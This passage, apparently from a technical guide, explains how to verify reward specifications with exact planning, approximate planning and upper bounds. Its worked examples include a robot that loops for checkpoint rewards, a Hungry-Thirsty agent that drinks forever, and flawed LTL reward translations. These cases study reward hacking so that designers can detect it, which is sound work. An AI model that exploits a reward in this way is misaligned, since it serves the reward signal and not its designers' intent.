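Undiscounted tasks with a finite return need another way to decide when to stop value iteration. Model checkers, programs that calculate quantities such as the probability that a system ever fails, have had the same problem. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds until about a decade earlier, with no sound rule for stopping. The solution is to calculate an upper bound as well and stop when the two are close enough. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that the problem affects practical benchmarks, while *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) finds that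 the usual stopping criterion meets its stated error in most cases studied. That criterion is therefore good enough for finding a counterexample plan, which a replay can confirm, but not for claiming that no such plan exists.

### Cost and other exact methods

With N states and M actions, a sweep takes on the order of MN² operations if any action can lead to any state. In most simulators an action has only a few possible outcomes, so the number of operations is roughly proportional to MN. With a million states, four actions and two outcomes per action, a sweep adds up eight million terms, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

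The number of sweeps rises steeply as γ approaches 1. Feinberg and He give an upper limit that a designer can calculate in advance. Starting from zero, their version of value iteration needs at most

log( (1 − γ)ε / S ) / log γ

sweeps, rounded up, where S is the difference between the highest and lowest values after the first sweep. S is 10 in the checkpoint loop, since the finished episode counts as a state with value 0. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 917 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 11,508 at γ = 0.999.

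*Policy iteration* improves a policy directly. It solves N equations with N unknowns to find the exact value of every state under the current policy, then switches to a better action wherever there is one. When no state has a better action, the policy is optimal, so the method doesn't need ε. In the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99, suppose we start with the intended policy, under which B is worth 10 and A is worth 10.9. Turning back at B would be worth 10.79, so the policy changes. Under the new policy B is worth 49.75, which is more than the 10 from going to the goal, so the calculation ends after two rounds.

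It helps to start policy iteration from the intended policy. If policy iteration finds nothing to improve, the intended policy is optimal. If it finds an unintended policy with a higher return from the start state, the designer has a counterexample plan. Each round can take a lot of computation, because solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of N³ operations, or 10¹² for ten thousand states. A common compromise, *modified policy iteration*, replaces the exact solution with a few sweeps in which the policy stays fixed.

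*Linear programming* finds the smallest values that are at least as high as what each action offers. For the checkpoint loop, a general-purpose solver would minimise V(A) + V(B) subject to

- V(A) ≥ 1 + γV(B)
- V(B) ≥ 10
- V(B) ≥ γV(A)

In exact fractions, the values at γ = 0.99 are V(A) = 10000/199 and V(B) = 9900/199. Exact fractions help when rounding could determine which of two actions looks better. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* says that linear programming often performs worse than other methods above a few thousand states.

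The problem's second form, called the dual, calculates how often the optimal policy takes each action, with later steps discounted. Littman and colleagues describe these numbers as a flow through the states. In the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99, the flow into the goal is zero, so the designer can see that all the return comes from the checkpoint.

### Fixed time limits

If every episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the planner uses *backward induction*, working backwards from the end. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, the planner adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state with one step left, and so on back to the start. This is the same as value iteration starting from zero, and Vajjha and colleagues prove that n sweeps give the optimal values for n steps.

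Unlike ordinary value iteration, the planner has to save the best actions from every sweep because, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the best decision generally varies with the time step. It also has to calculate each sweep from a complete copy of the previous sweep's values. Ordinary value iteration still converges if a program overwrites the values as it goes, but n such sweeps don't correspond to n steps.

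A time limit keeps the return finite, so the designer can set γ = 1. Here is the checkpoint loop without discounting.

| Steps left | V(A) | V(B) | Best action at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Goal |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | Goal |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | Turn back |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | Turn back |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | Turn back |
| 20 | 20 | 19 | Turn back |

With a limit of 20 steps, a robot that starts at A scores highest by visiting the checkpoint ten times and entering the goal on the last step. This scores 20, while going straight to the goal scores 11. With a limit of two or three steps, going straight would be optimal and the test would miss the fault.

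The looping robot reaches the goal in every episode. If the task metric is the share of episodes that end at the goal, the bad plan gets a perfect score. The designer would have to count the steps or watch the plan run to notice the problem.

A learning agent may be unable to follow this plan. Pardo and colleagues point out that, under a time limit, the remaining time is part of the state, and many agents don't observe it. If the robot can't observe the time left and always does the same thing at B, going straight scores 11 and looping scores 10, so the fault seems to vanish. The fault reappears if the robot can act at random, because entering the goal with probability 0.17 on each visit to B gives an expected return of about 13.4. The planned optimum of 20 still shows what the specification rewards, but an agent without a clock would misbehave differently.

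Time limits can also make the optimal policy more reckless. In a driving problem from Pardo and colleagues, a car stuck in a queue gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 probability of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.5, so the optimal policy overtakes. With two steps left, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 and overtaking 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the optimal policy waits. A designer who never wants the car to overtake would find the fault only by checking the last step.

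Sometimes the task has no end, and the time limit exists only to restart training often. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm add the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. An agent trained this way optimises the return without a time limit, so the designer should use value iteration for the endless task. If the training code treats the time limit as the end of the episode, the designer should use backward induction.

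### Checks on the solution

A bug in the planner can look like a fault in the reward, or hide one. Three checks catch most of the likely mistakes.

1. Reproduce known returns. The planner should give 6.38 for the start of Jueng's grid with its default rewards, and 49.75 for B in the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99. A case with random transitions is also worth including. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a 16-state icy grid from the OpenAI Gym collection. There, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.823 if there is no time limit. A reward of 1 for the goal and no discounting should give the same number.

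2. Replay the policy in the simulator and add up the rewards. The total should match the planned value, or the average should match it over many episodes if the environment is random. A clear difference means that the planner's table is not the true model, perhaps because the state leaves something out. In an endless task the replay has to be long enough. After 500 steps of the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99, about 0.33 of the return is still to come.

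3. List all the tied optimal actions in every state. Most planners report only one policy, and which one may depend on nothing more than the order of the actions in the code. In the example of the robot that mops one room and vacuums the other, all four policies can tie, and two of them are unwanted. With γ below 1 and no time limit, Feinberg and He's paper gives a simple criterion: a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it chooses one of the tied actions in every state. The list therefore covers all the deterministic optimal policies. If the values are only approximate, an action belongs on the list unless it falls short of the best one by more than twice the possible error. With γ = 1 and no time limit, a tied action may not be safe to choose every time, as Hahn and colleagues warn. Suppose the checkpoint pays nothing. Turning back at B is then worth 10, the same as entering the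 goal, because the robot can still come round and enter later. If it turns back every time, it gets 0.

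## What exact solutions revealed about rewards written by experts

Two groups of researchers have solved small environments to check rewards designed by specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid. More than half of the rewards favoured the wrong behaviour in some versions of the grid. Hahn and colleagues found that a general method for turning logical goals into rewards fails in environments with only four cells, even though the method came with a proof.

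### Thirty rewards for one small grid

Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid with food, water and 200-step episodes that Muslimani and colleagues later used for their alignment score. On each step the agent can eat, drink or move in one of four directions, though walls block some moves. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

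Each reward in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step matches the task metric exactly. Booth and colleagues call this the sparse reward. The best policy under this reward is to eat until thirst sets in, walk to the water, drink, and walk back.

The participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. All of them had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

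Booth and colleagues then checked every submitted reward by planning.

1. They ran value iteration on the sparse reward with γ = 0.99.
2. They ran value iteration on the participant's reward, using the discount factor that the participant had chosen.
3. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared the average number of steps without hunger.

If the averages were the same, they counted the reward as valid for that placement of food and water.

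| Grid | Participants | Shortest and longest distance from food to water | Valid with food and water on adjacent corners | Valid with food and water on opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 5 and 16 steps | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 3 and 9 steps | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

With only 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 47% figure runs from about 30% to 64%. Most participants were also students working under time pressure, and a team that spent weeks on a reward might do better. But the design problem was unusually easy, because participants had only four numbers to choose and every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Even so, 97% of participants added extra reward to guide the agent.

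Participants could easily have missed the fault during training. Food and water moved to new corners for each agent, and only four of the 12 possible placements put them on opposite corners. A participant who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing any of those four.

### Why the agent stays at the water

Booth and colleagues report the rewards written by two participants, P25 and P23. The optimal policy under P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, so the agent stays hungry but not thirsty. P23's reward is valid when food and water are on adjacent corners, but when they are on opposite corners, its optimal policy has the same result.

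| State of the agent | Sparse reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Comparing a trip to the food with staying at the water shows why. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it collects 0.3 per step under P25's reward and 0.5 under P23's. An agent at the food collects 1.0 per step for an average of nine steps before it becomes thirsty. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty. The next table shows how much undiscounted reward a completed trip gains or loses compared with staying at the water.

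| | P25, food 9 steps away | P23, food 3 steps away | P23, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps of eating | +6.30 | +4.50 | +4.50 |
| The step on which thirst sets in | −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| The walk back | −11.70 | −1.65 | −4.95 |
| Total | −6.05 | +2.85 | −0.45 |

Under P23's reward, a completed trip stops being worthwhile once the food is more than eight steps away. On some trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back without eating. Counting these trips makes nine-step trips even less worthwhile, but three-step trips are still worthwhile under P23's reward. Under P25's reward, a three-step trip roughly breaks even, and the discount factor can determine whether it is worthwhile.

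P25 chose the reward values by ranking the states from best to worst: neither hungry nor thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and both. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards over time. At γ = 0.99, standing at the water forever for 0.3 per step gives a return of 30.

Booth and colleagues analysed the notes from all 30 sessions and concluded that this way of thinking was the main cause of invalid rewards. They found that 83% of participants ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. The explanation fits the two examples well, but it can't be complete. About 25 people ranked states and 14 submitted valid rewards, so at least nine did both. Being aware of the problem was also not enough to avoid it. P23 remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent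 at the water, yet submitted a reward that gives 0.5 for that state.

### Limits of the validity test

Booth and colleagues' solutions are not quite exact. They stopped value iteration when no value changed by more than 0.01, which at γ = 0.99 guarantees only that the policy's value is within about 2 of the optimum. The practical error is probably much smaller, and the hand calculation agrees with their reported results for P23 and P25.

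The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but if no reward was larger than 1, value iteration would then stop after the first sweep. The participants' rewards varied in scale, and one had values up to 100. Anyone repeating the test could avoid this problem by rescaling the rewards first or setting the threshold relative to the largest reward.

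Comparing policies by the task metric lets a different but equally good route pass. However, if a good and a bad policy tie for the highest return, the reward could pass or fail depending on how the program breaks the tie. The test also evaluates the reward together with the participant's discount factor, so either could cause a failure.

Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one environment and that their test needs a known task metric, which many real tasks lack. In this case, though, a person watching the plan would almost certainly notice the agent drinking for 200 steps, even without a metric.

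### Rewards that suit one learner

The same study shows how little one can learn about a reward from a training result. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Trial and error would at least identify rewards that are easy to learn from if a reward that trains well with one algorithm also trained well with others.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, ten agents per reward, and repeated this with different settings. They ranked the rewards by the task metric summed over all of training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was only 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8. It was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction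 after each step.

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In a repeat with 1,000 agents per setting, agents trained with γ = 0.8 avoided hunger on about 47 of the 200 steps in an average training episode, while those trained with γ = 0.99 avoided it on about 6.

The researchers also compared Q-learning with three neural network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take longer to train, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by participants and valid in easy placements. PPO and A2C ranked the rewards somewhat similarly, with a tau of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. A reward can therefore pass the planning test in easy placements and still lead to poor training with a particular algorithm.

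Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each reward was tested with only ten agents. For one reward, the first ten runs gave a total of 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the confidence intervals were centred on about 139,000 for DDQN and about 15,000 for A2C, which is still a large difference but a much smaller one. The comparison between discount factors also mixes two effects, because changing γ can change the optimal policy as well as the learning. The comparison between learning rates doesn't have this problem, and it shows almost as little agreement.

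Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it works well with one algorithm or group of settings but another reward works better across a wider range. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements, 15 (68%) overfit their rewards. A participant counted as overfitting if a reward they had tried and dropped beat their final one with PPO, A2C or DDQN by a margin of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. This definition is generous, since a clear loss with just one of the three algorithms is enough.

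Some losses were far larger than the margin, though. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. A planner can check whether the two rewards have the same optimal behaviour.

### A reward with a proof behind it

Instead of choosing reward numbers by hand, some researchers write the goal in a formal language and let a program produce the reward. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which describes whole trajectories using a few operators. G means "always" and F means "at some point". G ¬blue means that the agent never enters a blue cell, F G green means that from some point on it stays in green cells, and G F green means that it keeps returning to green cells forever.

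A program can translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the trajectory and records what matters for the goal, such as whether the agent has ever entered a blue cell. The planner adds the automaton's state to the environment's state, much as the state for the cleaning robot that had to alternate between mopping and vacuuming needed to include the last tool it used.

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of good and bad sets of states. A trajectory meets the goal if, for at least one pair, it visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. The method turns each pair into a reward function that is positive in good states, negative in bad states and 0 elsewhere. The designer finds the optimal policy for each reward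 function and checks which policies meet the goal.

Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem about this method: if some policy meets the goal with probability 1, then there is at least one pair for which every optimal policy also does, when the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They tried the method on a grid and a traffic network and got reasonable behaviour on both.

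### The counterexample

Hahn and colleagues showed that the theorem is false. Their first counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner. Cell X is next to the start in the same row, cell Y is next to it in the same column, and the forbidden cell is diagonally opposite. The agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The goal is to settle in X or in Y forever without entering the forbidden cell.

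This is easy to achieve. The agent goes once, which takes it to X or Y, and then rests forever.

The automaton has two pairs, one for settling in X and one for settling in Y. Under the reward for X, an agent that lands in Y gains no more in the long run by resting there than by ending up in the forbidden cell. The optimal policy is therefore to go again and hope to return to the start. From Y, the agent enters the forbidden cell with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. If x is the probability of eventually settling in X, then

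x = p + (1 − p)² x, so x = 1/(2 − p)

With p = 0.5, the agent settles in X two thirds of the time and enters the forbidden cell the other third. The intended policy never breaks the rule, but it gets a lower return because it settles in X only half the time. The reward for Y has the same fault. Its optimal policy succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p), which is also two thirds at p = 0.5. Neither reward has an optimal policy that always meets the goal, however large the penalty.

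In the second counterexample, which involves a different mistake, the goal is to keep visiting green cells and never enter the blue one. The automaton has a single pair with no bad states, so there is no penalty. One action meets the goal with certainty, but another that can fail gives a higher average reward when p is above 0.5.

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem by comparing two policies. The first always visits a good state every ten steps. The second either visits one on every step or never visits any, with equal probability. With a reward of 1 per visit, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so the reward favours the second. But the goal requires only that the visits never stop, so the first policy is better because it is certain to meet the goal.

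Both environments are small enough to solve by hand. The theorem was supposed to hold for every environment and every goal, so one exact solution was enough to refute it, despite the good results on the grid and the traffic network.

### Translations that preserve the optimum

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a type of Büchi automaton, which has no bad states. A trajectory meets the goal if it takes certain *accepting transitions* infinitely often. They also added an end state to the environment. Each accepting transition takes the agent there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the end state.

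An agent that makes an accepting transition every ten steps is certain to reach the target state eventually, as is one that makes them on every step. An agent that makes only n accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζⁿ, which is small when ζ is close to 1. The optimal policy therefore no longer depends on how often the agent makes accepting transitions, as long as it keeps making them forever.

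Hahn and colleagues prove that, for ζ above some threshold, every optimal policy under this reward has the highest possible probability of meeting the goal. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) f < δ

where f is the largest average number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before it settles into its final pattern, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. With f = 20 and δ = 0.1, any ζ above 0.995 will do. If some policy can meet the goal with certainty, every ζ between 0 and 1 works.

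A numerical method may still need a high ζ to distinguish the policies. In one test environment, one route has accepting transitions throughout but ends where the goal fails, while the other has none until it reaches a point where the goal succeeds. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, a failing route would have a value of 0.999999 and a successful one a value of 1. Q-learning assigned the two routes equal values when ζ was low, and a planner with a loose stopping threshold could make the same error.

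Because the researchers had the true model of each test environment, they could use a model checker to confirm the learned probabilities of meeting the goal. They did so in all 21 environments, including both counterexamples and the grid and traffic network from Sadigh and colleagues. A designer can use this probability as the task metric instead of judging the plan by eye.

Other attempts had problems too. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, describe a method from 2019 that used a Büchi automaton with a constant reward and a single discount factor, and which later work also showed to be flawed. A widely used replacement has two discount factors. In accepting states the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B. In all other states it gets nothing and discounts by γ. With γ = 1, a trajectory that visits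 accepting states forever has a return of

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

while one that makes only n visits gets 1 − γ_Bⁿ. The expected return therefore approaches the probability of meeting the goal as γ_B approaches 1.

But setting γ = 1 creates a problem for the planner. Suppose one action leads to an accepting state that the agent never leaves, and another leads to a dead end with no reward. The accepting state has a value of 1. For the dead end, the Bellman equation reduces to V = V, so any number solves it. If the planner initializes the dead end's value to 2, that value never changes and the planner picks the dead end.

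The remedy is to start every value at 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that repeated updates then converge to the correct values for any fixed policy. But their error bound is too loose to use as a stopping rule. With γ_B = 0.99, five non-accepting states outside the dead ends and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the error only after about 280 million sweeps.

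All these discounted rewards need a suitable discount factor or ζ, which depends on the transition probabilities. A planner with the true model can work out this value, but a learning agent usually can't. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids the problem by using the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

This requires a reward with memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change the average. A small automaton called a reward machine can instead count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every goal in linear temporal logic, and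 that it can be built without knowing the transition probabilities. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of meeting the goal, so a nearly optimal plan is still informative. The general construction can produce an exponentially large machine, but if the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the goal's automaton.

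In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025, published in a journal in March 2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues adapt the average-reward approach to agents that learn without resets. Their method can also maximise a second, ordinary reward among the policies that best meet the goal. It is guaranteed to converge only if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good, and if no finite stretch of behaviour can violate the goal. Entering a forbidden cell even once violates the goal of avoiding it, so the guarantee doesn't cover either of the goals in the counterexamples to Sadigh's theorem.

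## What an inexact plan can and cannot prove

Most environments are too large to solve exactly, so a planner returns the best plan it found, and a better one may exist. Such a plan can still prove a specification wrong, and sometimes right, if the designer can put an upper bound on the returns of the plans that the search missed.

### Two best returns

Let J_all be the highest return any policy can get under the specification, and J_int the highest return any intended policy can get. The specification fails when J_all > J_int, because every optimal policy is then unintended. If the two are equal, at least one intended policy is optimal, though an unintended one may tie with it.

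An inexact planner usually doesn't find the exact value of J_all or J_int. Each plan it finds gives a *lower bound*, because the best return is at least as high as that plan's return. To prove that J_all > J_int, the designer needs a lower bound on J_all that is greater than an *upper bound* on J_int, a number that no intended policy's return can exceed.

A single demonstration doesn't provide that upper bound. Suppose a person takes 16 steps to reach the goal in Jueng's grid, where a pit pays +5. The walk returns 3.56, and a planner finds that walking into the nearest pit returns 4.00. Nobody wants the planner's higher-scoring plan, but the specification is fine, because an eight-step walk to the goal returns 6.38. The comparison proves only that falling into the pit earns a higher return than a slow walk to the goal. Ng's test has the same limit when it attributes the failure to the reward.

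Almost any imperfect reward misranks some pair of policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds even among policies within a small distance ε of the optimum. They also stress that a misranked pair is far from guaranteeing that an agent will exploit the error. Such a pair is therefore easy to find and is weak evidence about the optimum.

In Jueng's grid, an upper bound on J_int is easy to compute. The start and the goal are eight steps apart even ignoring the walls, so no walk to the goal can return more than 6.38. With a pit reward of +20, a plan that enters the pit returns 16.86, which exceeds this bound. The optimum is therefore unintended, even if a better plan exists.

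Proving the specification right requires an upper bound on the return of every unintended plan. With the pit at +5, a plan that ends in a pit collects +5 once and a negative reward on every other step, so it returns less than 5. A plan that never ends collects only negative rewards. Both returns are below 6.38, so the optimal policy goes to the goal. With the pit at +7, the same argument gives a bound of 7, which is above 6.38 and so doesn't rule out the pit. But the nearest pit is four steps away, which lowers the bound to 5.72, so the specification passes.

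Policies that act at random complicate this slightly. A policy that walks to the goal but has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the pit is, strictly speaking, unintended, yet its return is almost optimal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how every policy's visits to states and actions can be written as an average of the visits made by deterministic policies. A random policy is optimal only if all the deterministic policies in its average are optimal, so it is enough to bound the deterministic ones.

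### A short search and a near-tie

In the checkpoint loop, the designer accepts only the direct route, which gets +1 at B and then +10 at the goal. From A it returns 1 + 10γ, or 10.90 at γ = 0.99. Since this is the only intended behaviour, J_int is exactly 10.90. A planner that looks four steps ahead finds the plan bonus, back, bonus, goal, which returns

1 + γ² + 10γ³ = 11.68

This proves the fault, even though the short search falls far short of the true optimum, which is to loop forever for a return of 50.25. The shortfall does matter for judging how serious the fault is, because the four-step plan still reaches the goal and the optimal policy never does.

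The result also depends on which behavior the designer accepts. If one extra lap is acceptable to the designer, J_int rises to 11.68, and the planner has to find the six-step plan with two extra laps, which returns 12.45.

At γ = 0.95 the specification is correct by a margin of only 0.025, because entering the goal from B is worth 10 and turning back for one more lap is worth 9.975. If a planner's values can each be wrong by 0.02, it may value entering the goal at 9.98 and turning back at 9.995, which would make the correct specification look faulty. A guarantee that the plan is within 0.1 of the optimum doesn't prevent this error either, because the robot can make up to five extra laps from A and still meet it.

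The designer should report such a result as a near-tie rather than as a pass or a fail. The designer can reduce the planner's error until it is well below the difference between the options, but even with an exact answer, that difference disappears if γ rises from 0.95 to 0.952.

### When an inexact planner returns a good plan

If J_int is known, an unintended plan can be enough on its own to prove that the reward specification is wrong. But an inexact planner may stop before reaching a bad optimum, so getting an intended plan from it never proves that the specification is right.

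Karwowski and colleagues measured how often stronger optimisation makes behaviour worse. They generated small environments, including gridworlds and random transition tables, and drew a random true reward for each. They blended it with a second random reward to make imperfect versions, then optimised these with increasing strength. In 19.3% of experiments, full optimisation gave a lower true return than some weaker setting. In each of those experiments, a designer would have seen better behaviour from a planner that stopped at the weaker setting than from one that optimised the imperfect reward fully. The rewards were random, so the percentage doesn't carry over to rewards that people design.

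### Where upper bounds come from

Any plan gives a lower bound on the best return, but *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) calls getting an upper bound "less straightforward". One way is to solve a *relaxed problem*, in which the agent has all its real options and some extra ones, so the best return can't be lower than in the real problem. Ignoring the walls in Jueng's grid relaxes the problem in this way.

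A planner can also combine a relaxation with search. An *admissible heuristic* gives each state a number at least as high as the best return still available from it. The planner computes the return of every n-step plan and adds the heuristic value of the state where the plan ends. The highest total is an upper bound on the optimum.

How far the planner has to search depends on how tight the heuristic is. In the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.95, the robot at B can collect the +10 at most once and the +1 at most on every second step. This gives an upper bound of 10 + 9.74 = 19.74, which is admissible but loose. With this bound, the planner has to look 72 steps ahead from B to prove that turning back is worse than entering the goal. It would need only two steps if it could use 10 instead.

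Linear programming can justify the 10. Any numbers that satisfy all the inequalities in the linear program for the optimal values are upper bounds on those values, even if they are not the lowest possible. For V(A) = 10.5 and V(B) = 10, the checks are

- moving from A to B: 10.5 ≥ 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5
- entering the goal from B: 10 ≥ 10
- turning back at B: 10 ≥ 0.95 × 10.5 = 9.975

These three lines prove that no plan from A returns more than 10.5. The values 11.5 and 11 also pass the check, but they prove only that no plan from A returns more than 11.5. An approximate planner's values therefore give a proven upper bound if they pass the check, either unchanged or after a small increase.

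Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, call such a list of numbers a certificate. They argue for checking certificates separately because the program that solves the problem may contain bugs, use an unsound method, round its numbers, or rely on a faulty outside solver. They proved their own small checker correct with a proof assistant. For goals without discounting, a certificate for a lower bound must include distances to the goal as well as satisfy the inequalities, because a state that only leads back to itself could otherwise be assigned any value.

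If the environment is random, a relaxed problem can give the planner the random events in advance. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, the planner could be given the steps on which the agent will become thirsty. It solves many such episodes, each with its own sequence of random events, and averages the returns. This average estimates an upper bound on the best expected return, since the extra information can't reduce the best return. The designer should report a confidence interval because the average comes from a sample.

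This bound can be very loose. If a prize of 10 is behind one of two doors at random, an agent that can open only one door has an expected return of 5, but a planner that knows the right door gets 10. The usual remedy, described in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017), is to subtract a penalty for using knowledge of the future. The right penalty makes the bound exact, but finding it requires the optimal values, so in practice people build the penalty from approximate values. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) repeats the process to tighten the bound, and judges a policy by the distance between the bound and the policy's return. Apart from sampling error, this distance is a proven limit on how far the policy's return falls below the optimum.

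### A linear program for ties and near-ties

Listing the tied actions in each state works for exact ties but is awkward for near-ties. Suppose taking the worse action in either of two states loses 0.06, and the designer wants to examine every policy within 0.1 of the optimum. A policy can take the worse action in one state but not both, and separate lists for each state don't show this.

A linear program can instead find the worst task metric among all policies whose return is within ε of the optimum. Its variables are the visit frequencies x(s, a), which count how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for that action and m(s, a) the amount it adds to the task metric. The program is

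minimise Σ x(s, a) m(s, a)

subject to

- Σ over a of x(s, a) = I(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where the second sum is over all s′ and a′
- Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) ≥ J_all − ε
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The first condition requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, so that the frequencies belong to a real policy. The second keeps only policies with a nearly optimal return. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the general form of this program, in which an agent maximises one return while keeping others above set levels. Here the task metric is the objective and the return is constrained. The worst policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s, so the designer can replay it.

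In the checkpoint loop, let b be the discounted number of times the robot turns back, and let the metric be its discounted arrival at the goal. At γ = 0.95, starting from A, the first condition gives

- return = 10.5 − 0.025b
- arrival = 0.95 − 0.0975b

With ε = 0.1, b can be as high as 4, and arrival falls from 0.95 to 0.56. The worst policy turns back with probability 0.877 on each visit to B and makes about seven extra laps on average. With ε = 0.25, the worst policy never enters the goal, and a designer who looked only at the optimum would miss both results.

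At the tie, where γ is about 0.9512, the return does not depend on b, so a planner may output either the policy that enters the goal or the one that loops forever. With ε = 0, the linear program still returns the looping policy, because it searches all optimal policies for the one with the worst metric. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the set of optimal policies as the visit frequencies with a suboptimality gap of zero. If the worst metric in this set is acceptable, every optimal policy passes, including random mixtures.

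When the intent is a threshold on the task metric, the designer can find J_int by swapping the two roles and maximising the return while keeping the metric at or above the threshold. The designer then compares J_int with J_all.

The metric above is discounted, but designers often want an undiscounted one. For an episode with a time limit, the program can use a separate variable for each state, action and step, equal to the probability of being in that state and taking that action on that step. The return can then be discounted while the metric is not. For one placement of food and water in the 6 × 6 version of Hungry-Thirsty, this takes 144 states × 6 actions × 200 steps, or 172,800 variables. Booth and colleagues' validity test would then no longer depend on tie-breaking.

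The answer holds only for the start states in the program. In an ordinary decision problem, one policy can be optimal from every start state, but Tercan and Ozay point out that this stops being true once a second return has to stay above a threshold. They also show that the solution of the dual program gives a bound for other start distributions and thresholds without solving the problem again. By this bound, the worst arrival in the checkpoint example falls by at most 3.9 for each unit added to ε, so it is at least 0.17 at ε = 0.2.

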